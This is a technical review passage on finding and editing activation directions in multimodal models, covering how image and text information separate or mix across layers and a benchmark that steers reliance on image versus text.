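# Finding and steering the internal directions that carry image, sound and text information in multimodal models

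## How multimodal models process images, sound and text, and how activations are edited

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text and images, or text, video and sound. Most are language models with extra inputs. The most common type, the vision-language model, takes a picture and a prompt and replies in text. Its reply can draw on the picture, the prompt, and facts stored in the model's weights during training, and these sources can conflict. Some researchers try to change which source determines the answer by editing the vectors that the model computes between input and output. This method, called activation steering, leaves the weights unchanged. It is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a piece of information, or a tendency such as following the image, corresponds to a direction in the space of those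 vectors. Moving a vector along that direction should then strengthen or weaken the information or tendency.

### From a photograph to an answer

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a picture that conflicts with common knowledge. It pairs a square photograph, altered so that the Eiffel Tower stands in a desert, with the question "What is the Eiffel Tower surrounded by?" Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, serves as the example model here. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for how Gemma 3 handles images.

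Gemma 3's image encoder, SigLIP, was trained to match pictures with captions. It divides the photograph, at 896 × 896 pixels, into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors. The projector, which in Gemma 3 is a single linear map, then converts each vector to the width the language model uses. The resulting 256 vectors are the visual tokens, and each represents a square of the photograph 56 pixels wide.

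The question needs fewer processing steps. A tokenizer splits it into perhaps ten pieces of text, and the model looks up a stored vector for each piece. The visual and text vectors then form one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how this works in Qwen2.5-VL, a comparable model from Alibaba, where the patch vectors join the context just as word vectors do.

The model processes the sequence through a stack of transformer layers (34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3). After the last layer, it multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, such as "desert" or "city", appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

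This can work with little training. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined each of three language models to each of three image encoders and trained only the projector. An AI judge gave the nine models' captions an average of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for a fully trained Qwen2-VL. Layers trained only on text could evidently make some use of image vectors, which is one reason to try methods from text-only models on multimodal ones.

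Some current models depart from the usual design. Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one token. It also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the vectors in the first three language-model layers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines nine models that likewise take in visual features at several points. An edit made only where the visual tokens first enter the language model would miss the features added at later layers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoders. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes simple projections that map raw image patches and 40-millisecond slices of raw audio directly into the language model's space. The layers that produce the answer therefore also have to recognise shapes and speech.

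Models usually take in sound much as they take in pictures. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the model converts the waveform to a spectrogram, a chart of energy by frequency and time, and an audio encoder turns that into one token for about every 160 milliseconds. Other models use a shared vocabulary for images and text and learn to predict both. One example is Chameleon, which Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues build on in *MoMa* (2024). Chameleon replaces a 512 × 512 image with 1,024 codes, chosen from the 8,192 image codes in its 65,536-entry vocabulary. *LongCat-Next* (2026) extends this design to audio.

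### Hidden states, attention heads and directions

After each layer, the model has one vector per token, called a hidden state or activation. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has 48 layers, and each hidden state has 3,840 numbers, according to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026). Each token therefore has about 184,000 numbers across all the layers.

A layer does not compute its hidden state afresh. It adds to the one it receives:

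$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $a^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of its feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Anything an early layer adds to it stays there for all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at others, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average information from those positions. A mask prevents each text position from using information from later ones. If the photograph comes before the question, every word of the question can use information from all 256 visual tokens, and the final position, where the answer forms, can use information from both the photograph and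 the question. The layer then concatenates the outputs of its heads and maps them back to the width of the hidden state, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes.

A hidden state $h$ is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector $u$ of length one. The component of $h$ along $u$ is the dot product $u \cdot h$, and the projection of $h$ onto $u$ is that number times $u$. For example, in three dimensions, let $h = (5, 0, 2)$ and $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The component is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0 \times 2 = 3$, and the projection is $(1.8, 2.4, 0)$. The component depends on the first two coordinates of $h$, so neither alone is enough to calculate it. Directions in real models also usually spread over many coordinates.

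Several directions span a subspace, the set of all their combinations. If the directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ stand at right angles to one another, the projection onto the subspace is the sum of the separate projections:

$$Ph = (u_1 \cdot h)\,u_1 + \dots + (u_k \cdot h)\,u_k$$

A modality subspace is a subspace that researchers estimate carries information from one modality. How cleanly image and text information separate into different subspaces has to be measured.

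### Four ways to find a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts meant to differ in one respect, averages the hidden states of each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is the direction. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used this method to build directions for 67 kinds of behaviour, comparing prompts that bring a behaviour out with prompts that suppress it. The method's weakness is that if the two sets also differ in length or wording, the direction includes that difference too.

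Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It needs no labels, and keeping several of these directions gives a subspace. But the greatest variation may be unrelated to the property of interest. One way to address this is to apply PCA to the differences between paired hidden states, which cancels much of the content they share. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test both versions in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*.

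A linear probe is a classifier that computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ for each hidden state $h$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the sign of the score separates two labelled groups of hidden states, such as those from pictures with and without a dog. The vector $w$, scaled to length one, serves as the direction.

Researchers can also find a direction by optimisation. They edit the activations along a trial direction, measure how far the model's answer is from the wanted one, and use gradient descent to adjust the direction while keeping the model's weights fixed. This selects the direction for its effect on the output rather than for a pattern in the hidden states. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, methods that train their intervention, including probes, tended to strike a better balance between the wanted change and damage to the model than methods without training. However, gradient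 descent may overfit, finding a direction that works on the training questions but not on others.

### Reading information and showing that the model uses it

An accurate probe shows that information is in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. The probe's weights are separate from those of the later layers, so it may respond to a pattern along $u$ that no later layer responds to. A researcher could then detect the desert in the hidden states while the model answered "city", and erasing the pattern would not change the answer.

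Other ways of reading hidden states have the same limit. Krojer and colleagues compared the hidden states of visual tokens with those of words in about three million captions. An AI judge found a word related to the image among the five nearest words for 68% of visual tokens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied. This is good evidence about what visual tokens contain, but it doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on that content.

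Showing that a model uses the information in an activation requires an intervention, and the standard one is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and lets the second run continue. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to text-only models. Both prompts state that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital, but one adds an instruction to ignore the context and the other an instruction to listen only to the context. If copying certain activations from the "ignore" run into the "listen" run changes the answer from London to Paris, those activations must carry the choice between context and stored knowledge, because the prompts differ only in that instruction. Minder and colleagues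 patch only the last token, where the answer forms, and only the outputs of attention, which brings in information from the rest of the prompt.

### Four edits

Patching copies activations from a second run, whereas the edits below need only a direction and, except for ablation, a number that sets the strength. The table shows each edit applied to two hidden states, $h = (5, 0, 2)$ and $g = (-4, 3, 2)$, whose components along $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ are 3 and 0 respectively.

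| Edit | Formula | Result for $h$ | Result for $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, $\alpha = 2$ | $h' = h + \alpha u$ | (6.2, 1.6, 2) | (−2.8, 4.6, 2) |
| Scaling the projection, $s = 2$ | $h' = h + (s-1)(u \cdot h)\,u$ | (6.8, 2.4, 2) | (−4, 3, 2) |
| Clamping, $k = 10$ | $h' = h + (k - u \cdot h)\,u$ | (9.2, 5.6, 2) | (2, 11, 2) |
| Ablation | $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$ | (3.2, −2.4, 2) | (−4, 3, 2) |

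Addition moves every hidden state by the same amount. Scaling multiplies the component along $u$, so it doesn't change $g$, which has no component along $u$. A factor above 1 would make a negative component more negative. Clamping sets the component to a fixed value, so both hidden states now have a component of exactly 10 and no longer differ along $u$. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is the same as clamping to 0 or scaling by 0. None of the four operations changes the part of a hidden state at right angles to $u$, which in this example is the third coordinate.

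When $k$ is the component that a source run had along $u$, clamping is activation patching restricted to one direction. Li and colleagues use this operation to learn their direction, adjusting $u$ until the swap makes the model give the source run's answer.

The same $\alpha$ can change hidden states a lot in one layer and very little in another, because hidden states differ in size across layers. Ong and colleagues therefore scale $\alpha$ to even out the relative size of the edit across layers. They also edit every token in both the prompt and the reply. Other methods edit only the last token or only the visual tokens, and an $\alpha$ that works for one choice of tokens may not work for another.

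### Conflict items

A conflict item is a test question on which two sources support different answers. The photograph of the Eiffel Tower in a desert is a conflict item because the picture supports "desert" while the language prior, the answer that text training makes most likely before the model receives the image, is "city". The model's answer can therefore reveal which source it came from. An ordinary photograph of the tower in Paris can't reveal this, since the picture and stored knowledge both lead to "city".

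Even so, "city" might reflect a plain failure to make out the desert. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, guard against this in a benchmark of 2,000 items, each of which sets an image against a contradictory text passage. When they supplied only the image or only the passage, every model they tested answered with more than 95% accuracy. They also swap the order of the two answer options and discard an item if the model's choice changes with the order. What remains gives a measure of reliance, the Vision Ratio:

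$$\text{Vision Ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{vision}}}{S_{\text{vision}} + S_{\text{text}}}$$

$S_{\text{vision}}$ is the share of items on which the model's answer agrees with the image, and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the share on which it agrees with the passage. If the answer agrees with the image on 30% of items and with the passage on 45%, and the model gives no usable answer on the rest, the ratio is 0.4.

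A model that answers "city" to the desert photograph may have lost the information about the desert between the pixels and the last layer. Probes and similar readings can show whether the information is present. If it is, patching or ablation can test whether the model uses it. Li and colleagues report altered details that survive to the last layer without determining the answer. Measuring activations cannot settle whether the model should use the information, because that depends on what the user wants. Minder and colleagues give the example of a newspaper opinion piece. A user who asks for its main argument needs the model to attend closely to the text, but one who asks for criticisms of the argument needs it to draw on outside knowledge. Similarly, a higher Vision Ratio is not in itself an improvement, because users sometimes include a picture with a question that isn't about it.

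### Controls, held-out tasks and side effects

A large enough edit to a model's activations along almost any direction will change its output. A random control repeats the edit at the same size along a random direction, to measure how much of the effect is specific to the chosen direction. Yang and colleagues compute their control direction from the same training examples, but split them into two groups at random before taking the difference of means, which removes only the link to the concept.

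Random directions, used as controls, can also change a model's behaviour. Ong and colleagues found that they moved a judge's ratings of behaviour by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the typical significant side effect of a real direction. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), however, random directions partly succeeded in steering models on IMDb film reviews, though they failed on three other tasks. When the target was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, steering along a random direction drawn from a Gaussian distribution lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points on average over 11 tasks. Each steering method therefore needs to be compared with random directions on the same tasks.

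Held-out tasks test whether a direction works beyond the questions used to find it. For example, a direction found on questions about colour should also work on questions about size or number without further tuning. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test across languages. They took directions and steering strengths from English prompts and applied them to new prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The intended effect often persisted, but the side effects tended to get worse, mainly because replies strayed from the instruction and became less fluent.

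Steering one behaviour often changes others. Across three models, Ong and colleagues found significant changes of this kind in 33 to 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects, and it cannot in principle explain asymmetric ones. In one model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made replies admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Side effects therefore have to be measured on the abilities that matter, and at more than one steering strength, because Yang and colleagues found that wanted and unwanted effects generally grow together. They also compared activation steering with a written instruction in the prompt on two text models. No steering method on either model produced more of the wanted behaviour than the instruction did without also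 doing more harm to other abilities.

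## Whether images and text occupy separate subspaces

An edit can strengthen image information without also strengthening text information only if the two differ somewhere in activation space. The evidence comes from encoder pairs and vision-language models. Encoder pairs such as OpenAI's CLIP process a picture and a caption separately and compute one vector for each, while vision-language models pass both through the same layers.

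### The modality gap and narrow cones

Training adjusts CLIP's two encoders so that a picture's vector, or embedding, lies closer to the embedding of its own caption than to those of other captions. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that images and text still occupy two completely separate regions. All of CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the centres of the two groups are 0.82 apart. They named this separation the modality gap and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

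Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The hidden state $h = (5, 0, 2)$ from the earlier example has a length of about 5.39 and a component of 3 along $u$. Its cosine similarity with $u$ is therefore 3 / 5.39, or 0.56, an angle of 56 degrees.

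A group of vectors forms a cone when they all point roughly the same way, so pairs of them have high cosine similarity. Liang and colleagues compared every pair among 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained encoders and found average similarities between 0.47 and 0.56. These averages are high because two random vectors in hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a similarity close to 0. By their calculation, a cone with a similarity of 0.56 takes up about 16% of a circle, 3% of an ordinary sphere, and less than $1/2^{512}$ of a sphere in 512 dimensions.

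The cones exist before training. In an image network with random weights, the average similarity was 0.99, and 25 random initialisations of the same network produced 25 distinct cones from the same data. CLIP's two encoders therefore start in different cones, and training doesn't bring them together. CLIP's training objective only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, which is possible even if every caption is some distance away. A gap can also arise between two encoders that process identical data, so separate regions alone are not evidence of different information.

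*TokenSwap* (2026) uses the term "modality gap" differently, to mean the accuracy that models lose when images replace words in a question. The loss was 13.5 percentage points for one replacement and around 20 for more than one.

### Separate cones, shared weights

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, looked for cones inside language models. They fed images, video, sound and text to frozen language models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and trained only the projector. Cosine similarity was high within each kind of input and much lower between perceptual tokens (those from images, video or sound) and text tokens. Perceptual tokens also had larger norms than text tokens and changed less from layer to layer.

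The same weights nevertheless seem to handle different kinds of input. Shukor and Cord scored each weight by its size and by the activations that reach it, then kept the highest-scoring 50 or 70% for each dataset. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. It was 0.69 for two sets of questions about pictures and 0.67 for picture questions and sound captions. Random selections would overlap by 0.33 at 50% and 0.54 at 70%, and the scoring raises the overlap further because a large weight scores well on any input. Better evidence is that performance generally fell only slightly when they captioned one kind of input using only the weights selected for another.

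### How image information reaches the text in Chameleon and LLaVA

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 captioned photographs to measure the cosine similarity between image and text hidden states at each layer of Chameleon, Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision. Chameleon and Emu3 learned from images and text from the start and can produce both, while LLaVA-OneVision, like most vision-language models, began as a text-only language model. In Chameleon the median similarity stayed below 0.10 at every layer, so the image and text states were nearly at right angles. In Emu3 it fell from 0.2 to 0, and in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

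Cosine similarity can rise simply because all vectors gain a common component, so Serra and colleagues also grouped the hidden states into clusters. Every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only one modality, whereas many late-layer clusters in LLaVA-OneVision contained both. Shukor and Cord had found much less mixing in LLaVA-style models, probably because they froze the language model, while training LLaVA-OneVision also changed its language-model weights.

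Chameleon uses one embedding table for image codes and words, yet its image and text vectors stay nearly at right angles. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that a shared vocabulary removes the gap between images and text because the vectors for both then come from one table. But each code and word has its own row in that table, and nothing forces the rows for image codes to point the same way as the rows for words.

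Chameleon can still answer questions about pictures, so information must cross from one region to the other. Serra and colleagues looked for tokens that both receive much of the text's attention and carry the image's meaning. To measure meaning, they used pictures of 100 kinds of animal. For each picture, they found the 30 others with the most similar hidden states at a given token and calculated the overlap, the fraction that showed the same kind of animal. Attention alone would have been misleading, because in Chameleon's middle and final layers the last token of the image received 66 to 86% of the text's attention to the image but had an overlap close to zero. The end-of-image token, a marker that follows every picture, received less attention in those layers but had an overlap above 0.4. In LLaVA, the ordinary image tokens had an overlap above 0.4, and the end-of-image token had an overlap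 below 0.1.

Serra and colleagues tested these routes by zeroing the attention from text positions to chosen tokens in every head. The table shows scores on 2,000 VQAv2 questions about pictures and 2,000 MS-COCO captions. When the image tokens were blocked, text positions could still attend to the end-of-image token.

| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
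|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, most of the image information reaches the text through the end-of-image token, which Serra and colleagues call a narrow gate. In LLaVA, the information passes directly from many image tokens to the text, and the end-of-image token hardly matters. Emu3 lies between the two. Its captions depend more on the end-of-image token, but blocking the image tokens harmed its answers to questions more.

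Activation patching gave the same contrast. Serra and colleagues copied the end-of-image hidden state from a run on a picture of one animal into a run on a picture of another. From about a third of the way through the layers, this could make the model favour the animal in the first picture. At the best layers, it did so in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. It had no measurable effect in LLaVA, so the choice of tokens to edit depends on the model.

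The gate depends on how the model is trained, not only on its architecture. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, it learned to pass the information through other tokens, and blocking the end-of-image token afterwards did little harm. They attribute the gate to a combination of three factors: training from scratch on both modalities, learning to generate images, and image codes that capture local detail rather than meaning. Generating images is not enough by itself, because Janus and VILA-U also do so yet behave like LLaVA. The comparison can't separate the other two factors, since Chameleon and Emu3 have both.

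### Where visual tokens enter the model

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of feeding image features into a language model, keeping the training data, image encoder and language models the same across designs. One design places visual tokens in the input sequence, as LLaVA does. The other two inject image features again at each layer, either into the existing attention or through added attention blocks. In these two designs, the injected features never enter the residual stream, and visual tokens don't attend to one another.

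In a half-billion-parameter model of the first design, image and text tokens began in separate cones and merged by the final layers. In both injection designs, the two kinds of token stayed apart at every depth. The evidence is plots of three principal components, which could miss separation or overlap in other dimensions.

The models could still use images despite this separation. The design that injects features into existing attention scored nearly as well as the input-sequence design on most benchmarks, falling behind mainly on video and on reading text in pictures. Suharitdamrong and colleagues traced part of the difference to fine visual detail. When they filtered the finest spatial variation out of the visual tokens' hidden states, the input-sequence model's scores on text and charts dropped, but the injection models were affected far less. The input-sequence design also used more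 computation for the same number of passes through the data, which may explain part of its lead.

Mixing also need not increase with depth. Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, describe a layer's hidden states as 8,192 neighbourhoods, each with a centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions of its own:

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

The columns of $W_k$ are the neighbourhood's directions, $z$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The method, LENS, assigns every token to its most probable neighbourhood. A neighbourhood counts as mixed if neither images nor text makes up 80% of its tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the number of mixed neighbourhoods rose from 0 at layer 8 to 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL, it was 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27. The early peak fits Qwen3-VL's design, which adds image features to the first three layers.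 Even the highest count is less than 6% of all neighbourhoods, so most neighbourhoods contain mainly image tokens or mainly text tokens.

Images and text can occupy separate neighbourhoods and still correspond in meaning. Kachko and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet classes and tried to match photographs, pictures of the written class names, and the names as ordinary text. At several middle layers, matching by the cosine similarity of raw hidden states was correct only 0.4 to 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Matching by coordinates based on the neighbourhoods was correct more than 27% of the time. A low cosine similarity between images and text therefore doesn't show that they share no content.

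### One shared subspace and two unshared ones

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe each embedding from CLIP and five similar encoder pairs as the sum of a part in a shared subspace and a part in an image-only or text-only subspace. To find these subspaces, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions, or atoms, and represents each embedding as a combination of about 20 of them. They assume that a concept common to both modalities is, on average, equally strong in each, so they add a small term to the training loss that encourages matching images and captions to activate the same atoms.

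Most of the resulting atoms responded to both images and text and captured content such as colours, objects and actions. A few very strong atoms responded to only one modality and acted largely as a constant offset, which accounts for much of the gap. Other one-modality atoms carried information that varied from input to input, such as signs of poor cropping in images or patterns of names in text.

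This variation explains why shifting the means doesn't remove everything specific to a modality. Suppose an embedding has three coordinates: shared content $s$, image-only content and text-only content. Two pictures have the values $(s, 4, 0)$ and $(s, 6, 0)$, and two captions have $(s, 0, 2)$ and $(s, 0, 4)$, with $s$ averaging zero in each group. Subtracting each group's mean leaves the pictures at $(s, -1, 0)$ and $(s, 1, 0)$ and the captions at $(s, 0, -1)$ and $(s, 0, 1)$. The two means now coincide, but pictures still vary along the second coordinate and captions along the third, so they are still easy to tell apart. Ablating only the difference-of-means direction isn't enough either, because it removes one dimension and the unshared content occupies two. Setting both the second and third coordinates to zero leaves only $s$.

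Dhimoïla and colleagues found the same pattern in real embeddings. They tested for a remaining gap by measuring how far each picture and caption lay from its tenth-nearest picture. Shifting the means left the two sets of distances well apart, but removing the one-modality atoms made them nearly coincide. The removal changed recall, the success rate in matching pictures with captions, by no more than about 0.02 in five of the six encoder pairs. In CLIP's ViT-B/32 version, recall changed by 0.125, so the atoms removed from that model probably also carried some shared content.

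The division also depends on how the atoms are learned. Without the added term, the autoencoder reconstructed the embeddings about equally well, but some of its one-modality atoms carried shared information. Both versions failed to reconstruct 11 to 26% of the variation in the embeddings, which the tests therefore don't cover. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied only encoder pairs, so the same subspaces may not exist in a language model's layers.

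One of their examples uses a text vector to edit an image vector. To search for a sapphire, they start with the embedding of a picture of a ruby and add the embedding of the words "is not red but blue". The sum lies far from the embeddings of real pictures because the text embedding also contains text-only content. When they add only the shared atoms, the sum lies closer to the picture embeddings and retrieves the sapphire.

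### Steering image tokens with text, and text tokens with images

LENS tests whether something similar works inside a vision-language model. Kachko and colleagues move hidden states part of the way towards a neighbourhood's centre:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$$

They chose 100 neighbourhoods per layer, half dominated by text and half by images, and tried 15 values of $\alpha$ between 0.15 and 0.8. When they edited image tokens, they asked the model to describe a plain grey picture. When they edited text tokens, they had it continue the words "I think that". An AI judge rated eight replies for fluency and for how well they expressed the neighbourhood's concept, and the two ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

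At layer 8 of LLaVA-1.5, moving image tokens towards text-dominated centres scored 1.244, close to the 1.307 for image-dominated centres. Moving text tokens towards image-dominated centres scored 0.921. These are medians after choosing the best strength $\alpha$ for each neighbourhood, so a single fixed strength would score lower. LENS found no mixed neighbourhoods at this layer. The later layers could therefore use text-like vectors at image positions, and image-like vectors at text positions, even though such vectors seldom occur there without steering.

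This is good evidence that the two modalities share machinery, but weaker evidence that they share directions. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, an image token is mostly the centre of a group of text tokens, so the edit comes close to placing a word where the picture was. A grey picture also contains nothing that contradicts the new concept. Kachko and colleagues compare LENS with two other steering methods, which scored 0.094 and 0.227 when image tokens moved towards image concepts, but these comparisons don't show what moving towards random centres would do. When people rated 80 outputs, LENS had a median score of 1.64, compared with 1.43 for naming the concept in the prompt, though on LLaVA alone the prompt did slightly better.

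In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) show that a direction taken from a text-only model can change the colour that a vision-language model reports for an image. In a first demonstration, they took a direction for "red" from Gemma 2, the text-only model on which PaliGemma2 is built, and added it to the image tokens of a yellow-orange square in PaliGemma2. As they increased the strength, PaliGemma2's most probable colour changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

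In their main experiments, Gan and colleagues try to make the vision-language model's answers more accurate. For a concept such as spatial relations or counting, they run the text-only model on sentences that contain a word expressing the concept. They take the difference between the model's mean activations on the concept words and on the other words. They then add this vector to the vision-language model's activations, using 500 to 600 practice questions to choose the layer and strength. The table shows percentage accuracy on 150 further questions about spatial relations from CV-Bench.

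| Model | No edit | Text tokens edited | Image tokens edited | Both edited | Best written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

Most of the gain came from editing text tokens. This shows that the text-only model's directions still work after visual training, but not that image tokens share them. Editing only the image tokens increased the number of correct answers by four in one model and five in another, and reduced it by one in a third, changes too small to establish an effect. The gains in counting were smaller, at most 3.3 points. Vectors for one concept sometimes helped with another. For example, a vector for attributes improved answers about spatial relations, so part of the benefit may not be specific to the concept.

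The vectors did better on five other datasets, where Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength fixed and used 25 or 50 questions to choose which tokens to edit. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompting. The largest increase, from 59.8 to 94.0%, was for Idefics3 on CLEVR, a set of counting questions about simple shapes. Before the edit, the model had scored higher on the harder Super-CLEVR than on CLEVR, which suggests that something other than the difficulty of counting was lowering its CLEVR score. The vector may have corrected that problem rather than improved the model's perception. Testing random vectors of the same size would help to check this, but Gan and colleagues report comparisons only with prompting and other vectors learned from text.

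### Three meanings of "modality-specific"

A direction may be modality-specific because it separates image tokens from text tokens. A linear probe can find such a direction, and in Chameleon the separation is nearly complete. But even an untrained encoder puts its outputs in their own cone, so such a direction may carry no information about what a picture shows. Ablation is needed to test whether any ability depends on it, including abilities that involve no picture, such as Chameleon's reasoning in text.

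The term can also describe content that only one modality conveys. Poor cropping is a better example than redness, because a direction learned from the word "red" can change the colour a model reports for a picture. Researchers can look for such content by estimating one subspace from image tokens and another from text tokens, then comparing them using principal angles, a standard measure that *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) describes. Image directions at a wide angle to the whole text subspace are candidates for content unique to vision.

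Finally, a direction may control how much the model relies on one source over another. Such a direction need not carry content from either source, and neither a token's position nor the content of its hidden state is enough to identify it. Identifying it requires editing hidden states along the direction and testing the model on items where the two sources conflict. Li and colleagues found that editing along their learned direction raised average accuracy on such items from 14.7% to 37.7% across six models, whereas editing along a random direction lowered it to 5.9%.

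## A direction for trusting the image or the text, found from contrasting instructions

To look for a direction that controls whether a model relies on the image or the text, Zhang and colleagues give it the same contradictory image and text twice, with opposite instructions about which to use. They subtract the hidden states of one run from those of the other, average the differences over many image-text pairs, and use the result to steer the model. They test this mainly on MC2 (Modality Context Conflict), their benchmark of photographs paired with contradictory text.

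### How MC2 builds its conflicts

Each item starts with a photograph from the MS-COCO collection, its caption, a question and the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini then generate a different answer and a passage of about 40 words that supports it, keeping the rest of the scene close to the caption. For example, one photograph shows a birthday cake shaped like a fire truck, while the passage describes one that looks like a police car. For counting questions, the generated number differs from the correct one by one or two.

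An item is kept if two relatively weak vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-7B, can answer it correctly from the photograph alone and give the invented answer from the passage alone. Three people then check each remaining item. The finished benchmark has 250 items for each of eight question types: sports, attributes, sentiment, position, counting, colour, activities and objects.

The wording of some items favours one source. "How many people are in the photo?" is about the photograph, so a model that answers from the passage has arguably made a mistake rather than shown a preference. Another question is about what the cows are doing, but its passage mentions only sheep.

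### Which source the models favoured

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini without specifying which source to use. Fourteen of the 21 models followed the passage more often than the photograph. The other seven, which followed the photograph more often, were GPT-4o-mini, all three Qwen2.5-VL models and three of the four InternVL3 models. Among answers that matched either source, the share that matched the photograph, called the Vision Ratio, ranged from 8.5% for LLaVA-Next-7B to 81.5% for InternVL3-78B. Larger models had higher ratios in all five model families that the study compared by size.

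Even within one model, the ratio varies widely between question types. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the photograph on 78% of object questions and the passage on 14%, but on sentiment questions it followed the photograph on 18% and the passage on 69%. Weaker perception may explain part of such differences. LLaVA-OneVision-7B answered 84% of counting questions correctly from the photograph alone, compared with its average of 97%. That lower accuracy may justify relying more on the passage, but it hardly justifies following the photograph on only 2% of counting questions.

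Across ten models, the Vision Ratio had a rank correlation of 0.964 with average scores on standard tests of image understanding. Newer and larger models tend to score higher on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that favouring images makes a model better at understanding them. Steering is a better test of cause and effect.

### From two instructions to one vector

For each item $i$, Zhang and colleagues run the model once with an instruction such as "answer the question based on the vision context" and once with the same instruction for the text context. They record the hidden state of the last input token at every layer $\ell$ in both runs, and average the differences over $N$ items:

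$$u_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_{i,\ell}^{\text{text}} - x_{i,\ell}^{\text{image}}\right)$$

The vector $u_\ell$ is a difference of means. Both runs contain the same photograph, passage and question, so much of that content cancels out, and what remains should reflect the instruction. $u_\ell$ points towards trusting the text, and $-u_\ell$ points towards trusting the image.

They then look for layers where the difference is large on average and varies little between items. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these are layers 20 to 23. A scaling factor sets the strength of the edit:

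$$s_\ell = w\,u_\ell, \qquad w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|x_{i,\ell}^{\text{text}}\|}{\|u_\ell\|}$$

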